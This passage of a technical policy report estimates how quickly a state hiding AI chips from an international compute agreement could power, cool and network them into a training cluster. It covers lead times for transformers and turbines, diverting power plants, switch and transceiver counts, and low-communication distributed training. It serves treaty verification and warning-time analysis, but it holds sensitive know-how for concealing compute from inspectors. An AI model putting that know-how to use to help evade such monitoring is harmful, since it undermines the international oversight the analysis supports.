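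The effects of storage on seals, circuit boards and connectors are mostly inferred. Rubber hardens with age, and a dried-out seal may leak when the system is refilled with coolant. Moisture can condense on a cold rack moved into a warm hall, which is presumably one reason Gonzalez and colleagues want racks to adjust to the room before they are switched on. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* tell technicians to keep parts in antistatic packaging until installation. Static is mainly a danger during handling, so it threatens loose boards more than a closed rack.

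Firmware, the software built into each component, goes out of date in storage, though it doesn't decay. Lenovo advises owners to install the latest version on a new rack and warns that some clusters need matching versions throughout. A stock that a state gathered over several years would probably contain a mixture of versions. Updating the firmware is routine for anyone who has the files, which take up almost no space.

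Stored chips also lose value as newer ones appear. According to Mujtaba, Nvidia says Vera Rubin can train certain large models with a quarter as many accelerators as the previous generation. This matters only to a violator that wants to keep pace with the leading laboratories, since an old H100 in good condition is still as fast as it was when new.

None of these sources tested whether racks still work after years in a warehouse. A violator could leave out any racks that failed, so damage in storage would shrink the cluster more than delay it. If inspectors made the same kind of pessimistic assumptions that the IAEA makes about nuclear material, they would treat stored racks as usable and add no time for decay.

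### Racks and eight-chip servers compared

Rack-scale systems might be harder to hide and reassemble than eight-chip servers because they are tall and heavy, and most ordinary server rooms can't supply over 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling to a single cabinet. A state that wanted to run its hidden chips at many small sites would do better with air-cooled servers, which it could also use for inference while it waited.

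Racks have the advantage over servers in a warehouse, where nothing is running. To store 100,000 H100-equivalents as H100 servers, a state would have to hide 12,500 machines weighing about 1,600 metric tons in total. The same capacity in GB300 racks would weigh roughly 760 tons, assuming each weighs the same as a GB200 rack. Placed side by side without packaging, the 560 racks would cover about 400 square meters, slightly less than a basketball court. The racks weigh less in total because their newer chips are more powerful, although they weigh slightly more per accelerator (19 kilograms, against 16 for the servers).

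Intact racks are also quicker to reassemble. Each one arrives with 72 accelerators already connected, and technicians have 560 large units to place instead of 12,500 smaller ones. This advantage depends on having a hall that can power and cool the racks. Without one, a violator could have servers running in borrowed rooms before the pipes for the racks were installed. Their size does not rule out smuggling, since GB300 racks have turned up in Shanghai despite American export controls.

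Inspectors, however, would learn more from finding a rack than from finding a server. Under the MIRI draft, a single undeclared GB300 rack is a clear violation. A single H100 server is legal, so inspectors who found one would still have to show that it belonged to a larger stock.

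## Power, cooling and buildings

A state could truck its hidden racks to a new site in days, but they can't run until they are in a building with power and cooling. Many firms make the power and cooling equipment, so none of it is as scarce as AI chips, but most of it is slow to arrive because data center builders worldwide are ordering the same transformers and turbines. The delay for a hidden project depends on how much power it needs and how much of the equipment is already installed somewhere.

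### Electricity for each cluster size

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an eight-chip H100 server uses 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The building also uses electricity, mostly for cooling. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. Berg and Ho assume a PUE of 1.1, which brings the requirement to about 1,400 watts per chip. Network switches and storage raise it to roughly 1,500 watts per chip.

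An efficient new site typically has a PUE of 1.1. The average in China was 1.48 after a three-year efficiency drive, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025). At that PUE, each chip would need about 1.9 kilowatts even without counting the network, and 100,000 chips would need 190 megawatts instead of 150.

Newer racks need about half as much power for the same computing capacity. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 560 racks, which together draw about 70 megawatts. The total is 67 megawatts at the GB200's 120 kilowatts per rack, or 76 megawatts at the 136 kilowatts of heat that Lenovo lists for its GB300 rack. Real sites use slightly more, probably because of network equipment, storage and spare capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that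 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts in December 2025. Each of those chips equals about 2.5 H100s, so Abilene needed at least 80 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply 79 megawatts.

| H100-equivalents | H100 servers, whole site | GB200-class racks, computing equipment only | Comparable to the H100 figure |
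|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 0.7 MW | Three small gas generators of 0.5 MW each |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 7 MW | One 16 MW gas turbine that fits on a truck |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 70 MW | The first phase of the Abilene site (147 MW) |
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 350 MW | A large gas-fired power plant |

### From the grid to the chip, and from the chip to the outside air

Electricity reaches a large data center over a high-voltage transmission line. Power transformers in a substation at the edge of the site lower the voltage. Switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers) divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any section that develops a fault. Smaller transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage again, and distribution units feed the racks. If the grid fails, the batteries of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep the machines running until backup generators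 start. A site that needs only a few megawatts can usually do without its own substation, because the local network already delivers electricity at a lower voltage.

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant absorbs heat as it flows through a cold plate, a metal plate with narrow channels that sits on the chip. The warm coolant then runs to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water loop while keeping the clean coolant separate from the building's water. The building's loop releases the heat outdoors through a cooling tower, or through a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) if the weather is too warm. In a cluster of 560 GB300 racks, the liquid would carry away about 66 megawatts of heat and air handlers would remove another 10. Air-cooled servers need no cold plates or distribution units, but the air handlers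 must remove all the heat.

A violator could leave out the backup equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that many of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators and aim to have power only 99 percent of the time. Over a 90-day training run, that would mean about 22 hours without power. Developers regularly save a run's progress, so they can resume it after an outage, and large clusters often stop for other reasons anyway.

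### Waiting times in 2025 and 2026

Two consultancies publish many of the figures on waiting times. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske of Wood Mackenzie, gives average American waiting times for the second quarter of 2025. Linesight's *Supply chain* covers the Americas up to 2026. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), gives the fullest account of generating electricity on site.

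| Equipment | Wait after ordering | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average in 2025; more than two years on average and up to five in 2026 | Boucher and colleagues; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks in 2025; just over 30 to 40 weeks in 2026 | Boucher and colleagues; Linesight |
| UPS | Just over 30 to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Large backup generator | 100–105 weeks | Linesight |
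| Chillers, cooling towers, air handlers | 24–40 weeks | Linesight |
| Prefabricated cooling module | 38 weeks | Linesight |
| Gas turbine derived from a jet engine | 18–36 months, plus 2–4 weeks to install | Pandey and colleagues |
| Gas engine | 15–24 months, plus up to 10 months to install the larger models | Pandey and colleagues |
| Used or refurbished industrial turbine | Under 12 months | Pandey and colleagues |

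Other sources give different lead times. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports waits of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear but only up to 50 for transformers, probably because the transformer figure includes smaller units. pv magazine USA (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers. Linesight's figures leave out coolant distribution units, which a hidden stock of modern racks would need and which may also be in short supply. In a survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, summarized in Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector*, 83 percent of experts thought suppliers were poorly equipped to deliver advanced cooling for dense AI sites.

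New turbines have become harder to get since Pandey and colleagues wrote. By September 2026, manufacturers had no open delivery slots before 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A buyer in a hurry can take over another buyer's slot. In the clearest public example, this cost 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all expenses included. Gas engines are easier to get because their makers are expanding quickly. Holbrook and colleagues expect transformers and switchgear to replace generators as the main shortage.

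Queues cause most of these waits. Large transformers took about a year to arrive before the pandemic, so a government that moved its order to the front of the queue might wait months instead of years. But it could not cut the wait to a few weeks, because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a complete 100-megawatt data center, which is close to what the third reference cluster needs, typically takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. These times are counted from when a project has its main permits and a plan for its power. Each figure averages two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts on its own gas turbines. A government that had decided to break a treaty could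 shorten the wait for the grid by connecting its own project first.

### Faster routes to power

The best-known shortcut is xAI's in Memphis, where the company installed its first 100,000 accelerators in about four months. It used a former appliance factory instead of constructing a building, and it rented generators. Pandey and colleagues describe 16-megawatt turbines small enough for ordinary trucks, along with 34 truck-mounted systems powered by gas engines. Such machines can start running within weeks of delivery. One turbine could power 10,000 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 would need ten and one of 500,000 nearly 50, not counting spares. A violator would therefore need a large rental fleet nearby, or its own generators in storage.

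Training puts an unusual strain on generators because the chips calculate and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second at the Memphis site. The swings wore out the turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load. On a public grid, the spinning mass of many power plants absorbs some of these swings. A site with only its own generators needs batteries, flywheels or similar equipment.

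Off-grid sites also need spare generators and fuel. Pandey and colleagues work through two examples in which a 200-megawatt data center has 270 or 286 megawatts of generators. In Ohio, the energy company Williams is combining 30 generators of four different models to supply Meta with 200 megawatts, apparently because it took whatever it could get in time. Getting gas to a site can take longer than getting generators. The pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Trucks can deliver compressed gas in the meantime. But powering 100,000 H100s would take about 30 million cubic feet of gas a day, at the rate implied by a contract for another large campus, so a violator would do much better to build beside an existing pipeline.

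Temporary structures save time on the building. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with a SemiAnalysis analyst, reports that Meta is putting up tent-like data centers and aiming for six months per build. Six months is a target reported secondhand, and a tent replaces only the walls and roof. Factory-built electrical and cooling modules save more work. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that these modules reduce on-site labor by about 63 percent and licensed electricians' hours by about 85 percent. A secret project using them would need fewer outside workers but would still have to wait for the modules.

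The quickest way to power the largest clusters is to take over an existing power supply. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement for a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County to supply a 760-megawatt data center, enough for 500,000 H100s. The regulators required the plant to return its full output to the public grid within 30 minutes if the grid operator asks, but a government could order a similar diversion without that condition. It could also close a factory and use its power supply. A large aluminum smelter uses several hundred megawatts day and night, and its substation already has transformers, which can otherwise take years to be delivered.

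Taking over a working data center would save even more time, since the cooling is already there too. Inspectors would probably be watching the large AI sites, so a violator would be more likely to choose an ordinary cloud data center and replace its servers. Most such buildings can power and cool H100 servers if technicians space them far enough apart. Liquid-cooled racks would need new pipes, coolant distribution units and probably new power cables.

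### Emergency powers

Berg and Ho argue that a determined government could find far more electricity than any hidden cluster would need. Their example is an American project, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, that brings together 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They calculate that it would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct much of it to one place. Or it could enlarge a site such as Abilene and requisition electricity from nearby plants, which would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity. The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. The government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

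The 7.4-gigawatt figure optimistically assumes that future chips will need only about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. Today's racks use around 700, so with current hardware the project would need nearly 20 gigawatts. Berg and Ho also wrote in mid-2025, before new turbines sold out until 2030. But a hidden cluster of 500,000 H100s needs only 0.75 gigawatts, a tenth of what they thought the government could find. Much of their case also relies on diverting power from plants that already exist or are under construction.

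*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. The disagreement is mostly about scale and legal powers. CSIS is concerned with an industry that wants to add tens of gigawatts and has to wait its turn to connect to the grid. American data centers have a capacity of about 24 gigawatts in 2026, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by the American Public Power Association. The largest reference cluster would need 3 percent of that, which a government could seize from existing users without building anything.

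Secrecy would make this harder. Berg and Ho leave open how secret their project would be, and a president could hardly requisition a nuclear plant without attracting attention. A hidden project would have to choose less conspicuous power sources or accept that its warning margin might start to run out as soon as it took the power.

### Spare capacity in China

China has much more spare electricity than the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the American grid has almost no room left for large new users and will fall short of its required reserves by 2027. A climate and energy analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal says China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times the American figure. Most of it was wind and solar, which can't run a cluster around the clock on their own, but 54 gigawatts came from coal and gas, enough to power the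 largest reference cluster 72 times over. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

Government policy also favors large new users of electricity in remote areas. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, explains that the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power and encourages direct connections between data centers and renewable power plants. The biggest groups of data centers are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar plants often have to cut their output because nobody can use the power. A new hall with a large power supply would not be unusual there.

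Many existing data centers also seem to be underused. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts utilization at some western sites as low as 20 to 30 percent. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that up to 80 percent of China's new capacity was unused. That account describes early 2025, and demand for AI has grown greatly since. An underused hall may also be full of lightly used servers, which a violator would have to remove first.

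The Strategist attributes the low utilization to poor fiber-optic connections, a lack of skilled workers and a mixture of incompatible chips. Only the shortage of workers would be a serious problem for a hidden cluster, because training doesn't require a fast connection to distant customers and the violator would bring its own chips.

Data center size is a more serious limit. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 Chinese AI data centers, 106 of them in operation. It reports that 184 of the 207 have a combined capacity, built or announced, of at least 750 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations, the average site has the capacity of about 4,100 H100s. A site that size could easily hold the smallest reference cluster, and could hold the second-smallest if its racks were modern enough. Only a few campuses on the scale of Horinger could hold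 100,000 H100-equivalents.

If China had to build, it would still have to wait for equipment. Wylie (2026), in *Long Lead Equipment*, reports that chillers, transformers and UPS systems in the Asia-Pacific region often take more than a year to arrive, and generators sometimes take almost two. But factories in China make most of this equipment, so Beijing could move a favored project to the front of the queue. The United States imports most of its large transformers, so it could do this only with those made domestically.

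### The size at which power becomes the longest task

If a violator has to order everything new, power and cooling take longer than any work on the racks, whatever the size of the cluster. Even the most pessimistic estimate for assembling 10,000 GB200 trays from parts was 75 days, while ordinary cooling equipment takes about half a year to arrive. The size of the cluster determines whether the violator can avoid ordering new equipment.

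The following estimates are rough. The four-month figure for 100,000 chips comes from xAI, the six-month figure from Meta's target, and the 13-month figure from the time it took to switch on the first phase at Abilene. The rest are inferences from the waiting times above.

| H100-equivalents | All equipment ordered new | Existing building, with rented or diverted power | Powered and cooled hall ready in advance |
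|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6–9 months | 1–4 weeks | Days |
| 10,000 | 7–10 months | 1–3 months | Days to 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 13–30 months | 4–6 months | 1–4 weeks |
| 500,000 | 2 years or more | 6–12 months | Several weeks |

Many factories and data centers can supply 1.5 megawatts, a fair number can supply 15, and far fewer can supply 150. For a violator that hasn't prepared, securing power probably becomes the longest task somewhere between 20 and 50 megawatts, where a site needs its own substation or several large generators. That much power can run roughly 13,000 to 33,000 H100s, or 25,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents in newer racks. The threshold is probably higher in China, because more sites there have spare power.

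Liquid-cooled racks can delay even smaller clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 56 racks, and 8 megawatts of electricity should be easy to find, but a building with enough coolant distribution units and pipes is harder to find. A violator with modern racks might therefore wait longest for cooling, even though it would need only half as much electricity as one with H100 servers.

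A state can avoid most of this delay by preparing in advance. Before an agreement, a large data center is a normal investment, and a state could build one with more power and cooling than its declared chips require. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's construction cost, and an Epoch AI estimate of about 70 percent. A data center complete except for its computing equipment would therefore cost between a quarter and two-fifths as much as the equipment itself. A government that has already decided to keep back billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford that.

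An agreement might create such halls by accident. The MIRI draft requires states to move their chips into monitored facilities, which would leave some of the original data centers empty with power and cooling still connected. A violator that reoccupied one would mainly have to place its racks, connect and fill the coolant loops, and check them for leaks.

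## Switches, cables and optical links

Once the racks have power and coolant, the back-end network must connect them into one cluster. This network grows faster than the number of chips. A state that had stored only accelerators would also have to obtain switches and optical parts, and by 2026 demand for the optical parts was well above supply.

### What the chips send each other

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways at once, and each produces different traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones in *Agora*.

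| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the training data | Corrections to all the parameters | Once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the calculation in each layer | Partial results | In every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of its last layer, and error signals on the way back | For every small batch of data |
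| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | The data each expert should process, then the results | Twice in every layer that has experts |

An expert is one of many alternative blocks within a layer. In DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, such a layer has 256 experts. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens share, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Because the experts sit on different chips, each chip must send data to many others and collect the results before the next layer can start.

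Developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Avraham and colleagues give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between accelerators in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Tensor parallelism, which produces the heaviest traffic, therefore usually stays inside a server or a rack, while data and pipeline parallelism use the back-end network. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s using all three and a fourth method that splits long texts among chips.

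Even data parallelism, which communicates least often, needs a fast network. A trillion-parameter model has about 2,000 gigabytes of corrections, and the standard way of combining them moves about twice that amount to and from each copy of the model. If 128 chips share a copy and each has a network port of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, the exchange takes about 0.6 seconds. DeepSeek-V3's training steps took about 20 seconds, so it would add 3 percent to each step. If the copy had only a one-gigabit internet connection, the exchange at each of a long run's many thousands of steps would take almost nine hours.

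### How the network grows in steps

One switch can connect only as many chips as it has ports, so large clusters use several layers of switches. The most common design is the fat tree. A full fat tree is non-blocking, which means all the chips can send at full speed at once.

A two-layer network of switches with k ports each can connect up to k²/2 chips. Each bottom switch uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the top layer, so it can carry as much traffic up as down. Each of its k/2 upward links goes to a different top switch. A top switch can therefore connect to k bottom switches, one per port, and each bottom switch connects k/2 chips.

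A third layer raises the total to k³/4 chips. In each block, k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle switches connect (k/2)² chips, and the top layer joins k such blocks. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (Cano, Brinza and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, 2(k/2)ⁿ chips for n layers.

| Ports per switch | Most chips with two layers | Most chips with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
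| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |

Switches for InfiniBand, the fast network technology that Nvidia sells, typically had 64 ports in 2025, while comparable Ethernet switches often had 128, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. Some newer InfiniBand switches have 144.

Every added layer makes the network more expensive because it adds one link and two switch ports per chip. With two layers, each chip accounts for two links, one to the bottom layer and one from there to the top, and for three switch ports. With three layers, it accounts for three links and five ports, the same numbers *RailX* (2025) gives for NVL72 racks, and with four layers, four links and seven ports.

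Most of these links are optical because copper cables work only over about 3 to 5 meters at these speeds, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Longer links use glass fiber. Each end of an optical link needs a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. A fully optical network needs two transceivers per chip for each layer of switches, so it needs four per chip with two layers, six with three and eight with four.

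### Switches and transceivers for the four cluster sizes

These estimates assume a non-blocking network with only optical links and one port per chip. They leave out spare parts and the separate networks for storage and management. The four clusters of GB300 racks contain 432, about 4,000, about 40,000 and about 200,000 chips. Each entry lists the numbers of layers, switches and transceivers, in that order.

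| H100-equivalents | H100s, 64-port switches | H100s, 144-port switches | GB300 racks, 144-port switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 / 48 / 4,000 | 2 / 21 / 4,000 | 2 / 9 / 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 3 / 780 / 60,000 | 2 / 210 / 40,000 | 2 / 84 / 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 / 11,000 / 800,000 | 3 / 3,500 / 600,000 | 3 / 1,400 / 240,000 |
| 500,000 | 4 / 55,000 / 4 million | 3 / 17,000 / 3 million | 3 / 7,000 / 1.2 million |

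With 64-port switches, a cluster of more than 2,048 chips needs a third layer of switches. As a result, 10,000 H100s need 16 times as many switches as 1,000 do, though there are only ten times as many chips. Above 65,536 chips, the cluster needs a fourth layer, which Cano and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. With 144-port switches, 10,000 H100s just fit into two layers, so the third layer becomes necessary between the second and third cluster sizes.

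Builders can avoid adding a third layer of switches. DeepSeek designed a network in which each of a server's eight chips connects to a different two-layer network, called a plane. Each plane can hold 2,048 chips, so the full design can connect 16,384 chips with only 768 switches. To send data to another plane, a chip first passes it to another chip in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that this network costs $4,390 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. In a test on 2,048 chips, a model trained as fast on this network as on a conventional one. DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 chips this way and attributes the small number to "policy and regulatory constraints."

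Newer switches extend this approach to much larger clusters. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) describes a switch that an operator can configure with 64 very fast ports or up to 512 slower ones. With 512 ports, two layers of switches can connect 131,072 chips, though each chip then needs connections to several planes to get its full speed. A violator with this equipment could build the 100,000-chip cluster without a third layer. If it had stored older switches along with older chips, the larger counts in the table would apply.

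Copper cables can also replace the first optical link if the bottom switches are within a few meters of the chips, which saves two transceivers per chip. For the 100,000 cluster of GB300 racks, that would cut the number of transceivers from 240,000 to 160,000.

### The time it takes to connect everything

Technicians have to run, connect and check each link outside the racks. With three layers of switches, the 560 GB300 racks of the 100,000 cluster need about 120,000 links. If each link takes one technician ten minutes, 100 technicians working ten hours a day would complete 6,000 links a day and finish in 20 days.

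| H100-equivalents | GB300 racks: links | Days for 100 technicians | H100s, 144-port switches: links | Days for 100 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | Less than 1 | 2,000 | Less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 1–2 | 20,000 | 3–4 |
| 100,000 | 120,000 | 20 | 300,000 | 50 |
| 500,000 | 600,000 | 100 | 1.5 million | 250 |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the results change in proportion to it. The results are at least consistent with the four months xAI took to build its Memphis cluster, including the network. A larger crew would be faster until people started getting in each other's way, but a secret project has reasons to keep its crew small.

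Cabling adds little or no delay if the violator is still waiting for power, because technicians can lay the network in the meantime. In a hall that already has power and cooling, the remaining building work takes one to four weeks, so the network could easily become the longest task. A state that wanted to be ready quickly would have reason to install the switches and fiber in advance, leaving only the last connections to the racks.

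### The shortage of lasers, and China's advantage

A violator that hasn't stored network equipment would have to buy it in a very tight market. *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, predicted that shipments of transceivers with speeds of at least 800 gigabits a second would grow from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. It attributed the shortage to the transceivers' lasers. Nvidia had reserved so much of the capacity for one important type of laser that lead times stretched beyond 2027.

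Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* forecasts shipments of about 150 million of these transceivers over 2026 and 2027 and also identifies lasers as the bottleneck. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* puts demand for fast data center optics roughly 30 percent above supply. *The Laser Ceiling*, from the investor newsletter nexusfinance, reports a similar gap between supply and demand at the American laser maker Lumentum. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, reportedly said in July 2026 that the gap had widened to more than 30 percent, even though the company had doubled its laser chip shipments in a year.

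Manufacturers are adding capacity. TrendForce (2026) names Lumentum, Coherent and Applied Optoelectronics in the United States and ELASER and LuxNet in Taiwan. Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric are major laser suppliers in Japan. Fiber supplies are also strained, according to KrASIA's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech*. Waiting times for switches are less well documented, but switches need transceivers for any connection too long for copper cables.

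A shortage on this scale matters much more to an ordinary customer than to a government. A 100,000-chip cluster of GB300 racks needs 240,000 transceivers, which is 0.4 percent of TrendForce's forecast for 2026, or about a day and a half of world production. The largest cluster would need about a week's production. A government that could take over a few factories' output would get the transceivers quickly, while a company that placed a new order might wait more than a year. Clusters of H100s mostly use slower transceivers, which these totals don't include.

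China depends on foreign companies for the best accelerators, but it is unusually well placed to obtain optical transceivers. KrASIA reports that Chinese companies cover nearly the whole supply chain for them, from materials and fiber to finished modules. The largest Chinese maker, Zhongji Innolight, is a major supplier to Google's data centers, and Eoptolink is another important exporter. Beijing could direct either company to fill a domestic order first. The main processor in each transceiver still comes from American chip designers, so an embargo on these processors would eventually hurt production, but it would not affect modules already finished.

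A state could avoid the problem entirely by buying network equipment before an agreement. Data center owners buy transceivers by the hundred thousand, so a large order would attract little notice, and the transceivers would take up far less space than the racks. Unless the agreement also limited stocks of network equipment, inspectors would have to assume that a state with hidden racks had hidden switches and transceivers too.

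### Training on a thinner or older network

A violator short of switches could build a network with less capacity. DeepSeek did this openly with an earlier cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes about 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, divided between two two-layer networks that are joined by a limited number of links. Each network has 40 bottom switches and 20 top switches, which provide 800 ports, the number the formula gives for 40-port switches.

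This design needed 122 switches, compared with 200 for a three-layer design, and cost about 40 percent less. It also gave each server roughly one port, whereas a modern H100 cluster gives one to every chip. DeepSeek's engineers report that even tasks using every server ran efficiently. But an A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so it has less data to send in the same time.

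DeepSeek-V3 is a more demanding example. Its developers used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. Links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The developers stopped using tensor parallelism for training and gave every chip its own network port. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which halved the worst-case traffic between servers. The chips still achieved 39 or 44 percent of their peak speed, depending on how one counts the operations, both well within the usual range.

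Lower bandwidth would also have a limited effect on the trillion-parameter example. At half the bandwidth, the exchange would take 1.25 seconds instead of 0.6, and a 90-day run would take about three days longer. At one-eighth, the exchange would take 5 seconds, and the run would last 109 days. Developers can reduce the delay by sending some corrections while the chips are still calculating others. But this example includes only data parallelism. Expert parallelism would slow training more if its traffic had to cross the low-bandwidth part of the network, because the chips wait for data in every layer.

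DeepSeek's very skilled engineers designed the model and the network together, so a less capable team with the same hardware would probably lose more performance. Even so, a violator that lacked switches would do better to start training on a thin network than to wait a year for a full one, and it could add switches during the run.

### Whether all the chips need to be in one place

Large companies already connect data centers that are far apart. *PowerScale* (2026) gives Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as an example of an industrial system that divides one model among several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over many large data centers and found it technically feasible. Such projects depend on dedicated fiber between sites, which has far more capacity than an ordinary internet connection.

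Ordinary training methods are impractical over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with plain data parallelism over typical internet links would take 5,000 years. The alternative is to communicate much less often. The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023.

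In DiLoCo, every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on different data for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ, and sends only the total change, θ − θₘ. The sites average these changes, use the result to update the shared parameters, and start the next round. If H is 100, they communicate once every 100 steps, instead of at every step as in ordinary training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the resulting model may be worse than if the sites had communicated at every step.

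DiLoCo cuts the total traffic but still sends it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips continue to train. In both, a slow site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this dependence with a central program that combines whatever updates have arrived, and a site that fails can rejoin later.

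*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also used this version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

Independent groups have trained larger models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compressed each update by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged updates every 30 steps, which cut total traffic by a factor of over 4,000 compared with ordinary data parallelism. Avraham and colleagues also used pipeline parallelism, so no participant had to hold the whole model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the early part of a run with an even larger model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) joined three supercomputers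 with different hardware and job scheduling.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Setting | Efficiency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over the same distance |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | About 20 groups of eight Nvidia B200s | Chips computed 94.5 percent of the time |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips | 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized H100 run |
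| Cruz | 100 billion | Single A100s around the world, early in the run | About 65 percent of data center speed |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | Small | Three supercomputers | 6 percent of time lost to communication, but clearly worse predictions |

These percentages measure different things. A system can keep its chips busy while its model learns less from each calculation, as happened with the three supercomputers, which exchanged updates only every 1,000 steps. Their model had a perplexity of 34.7 on new text, against 28.2 for a model trained at one site for the same number of steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

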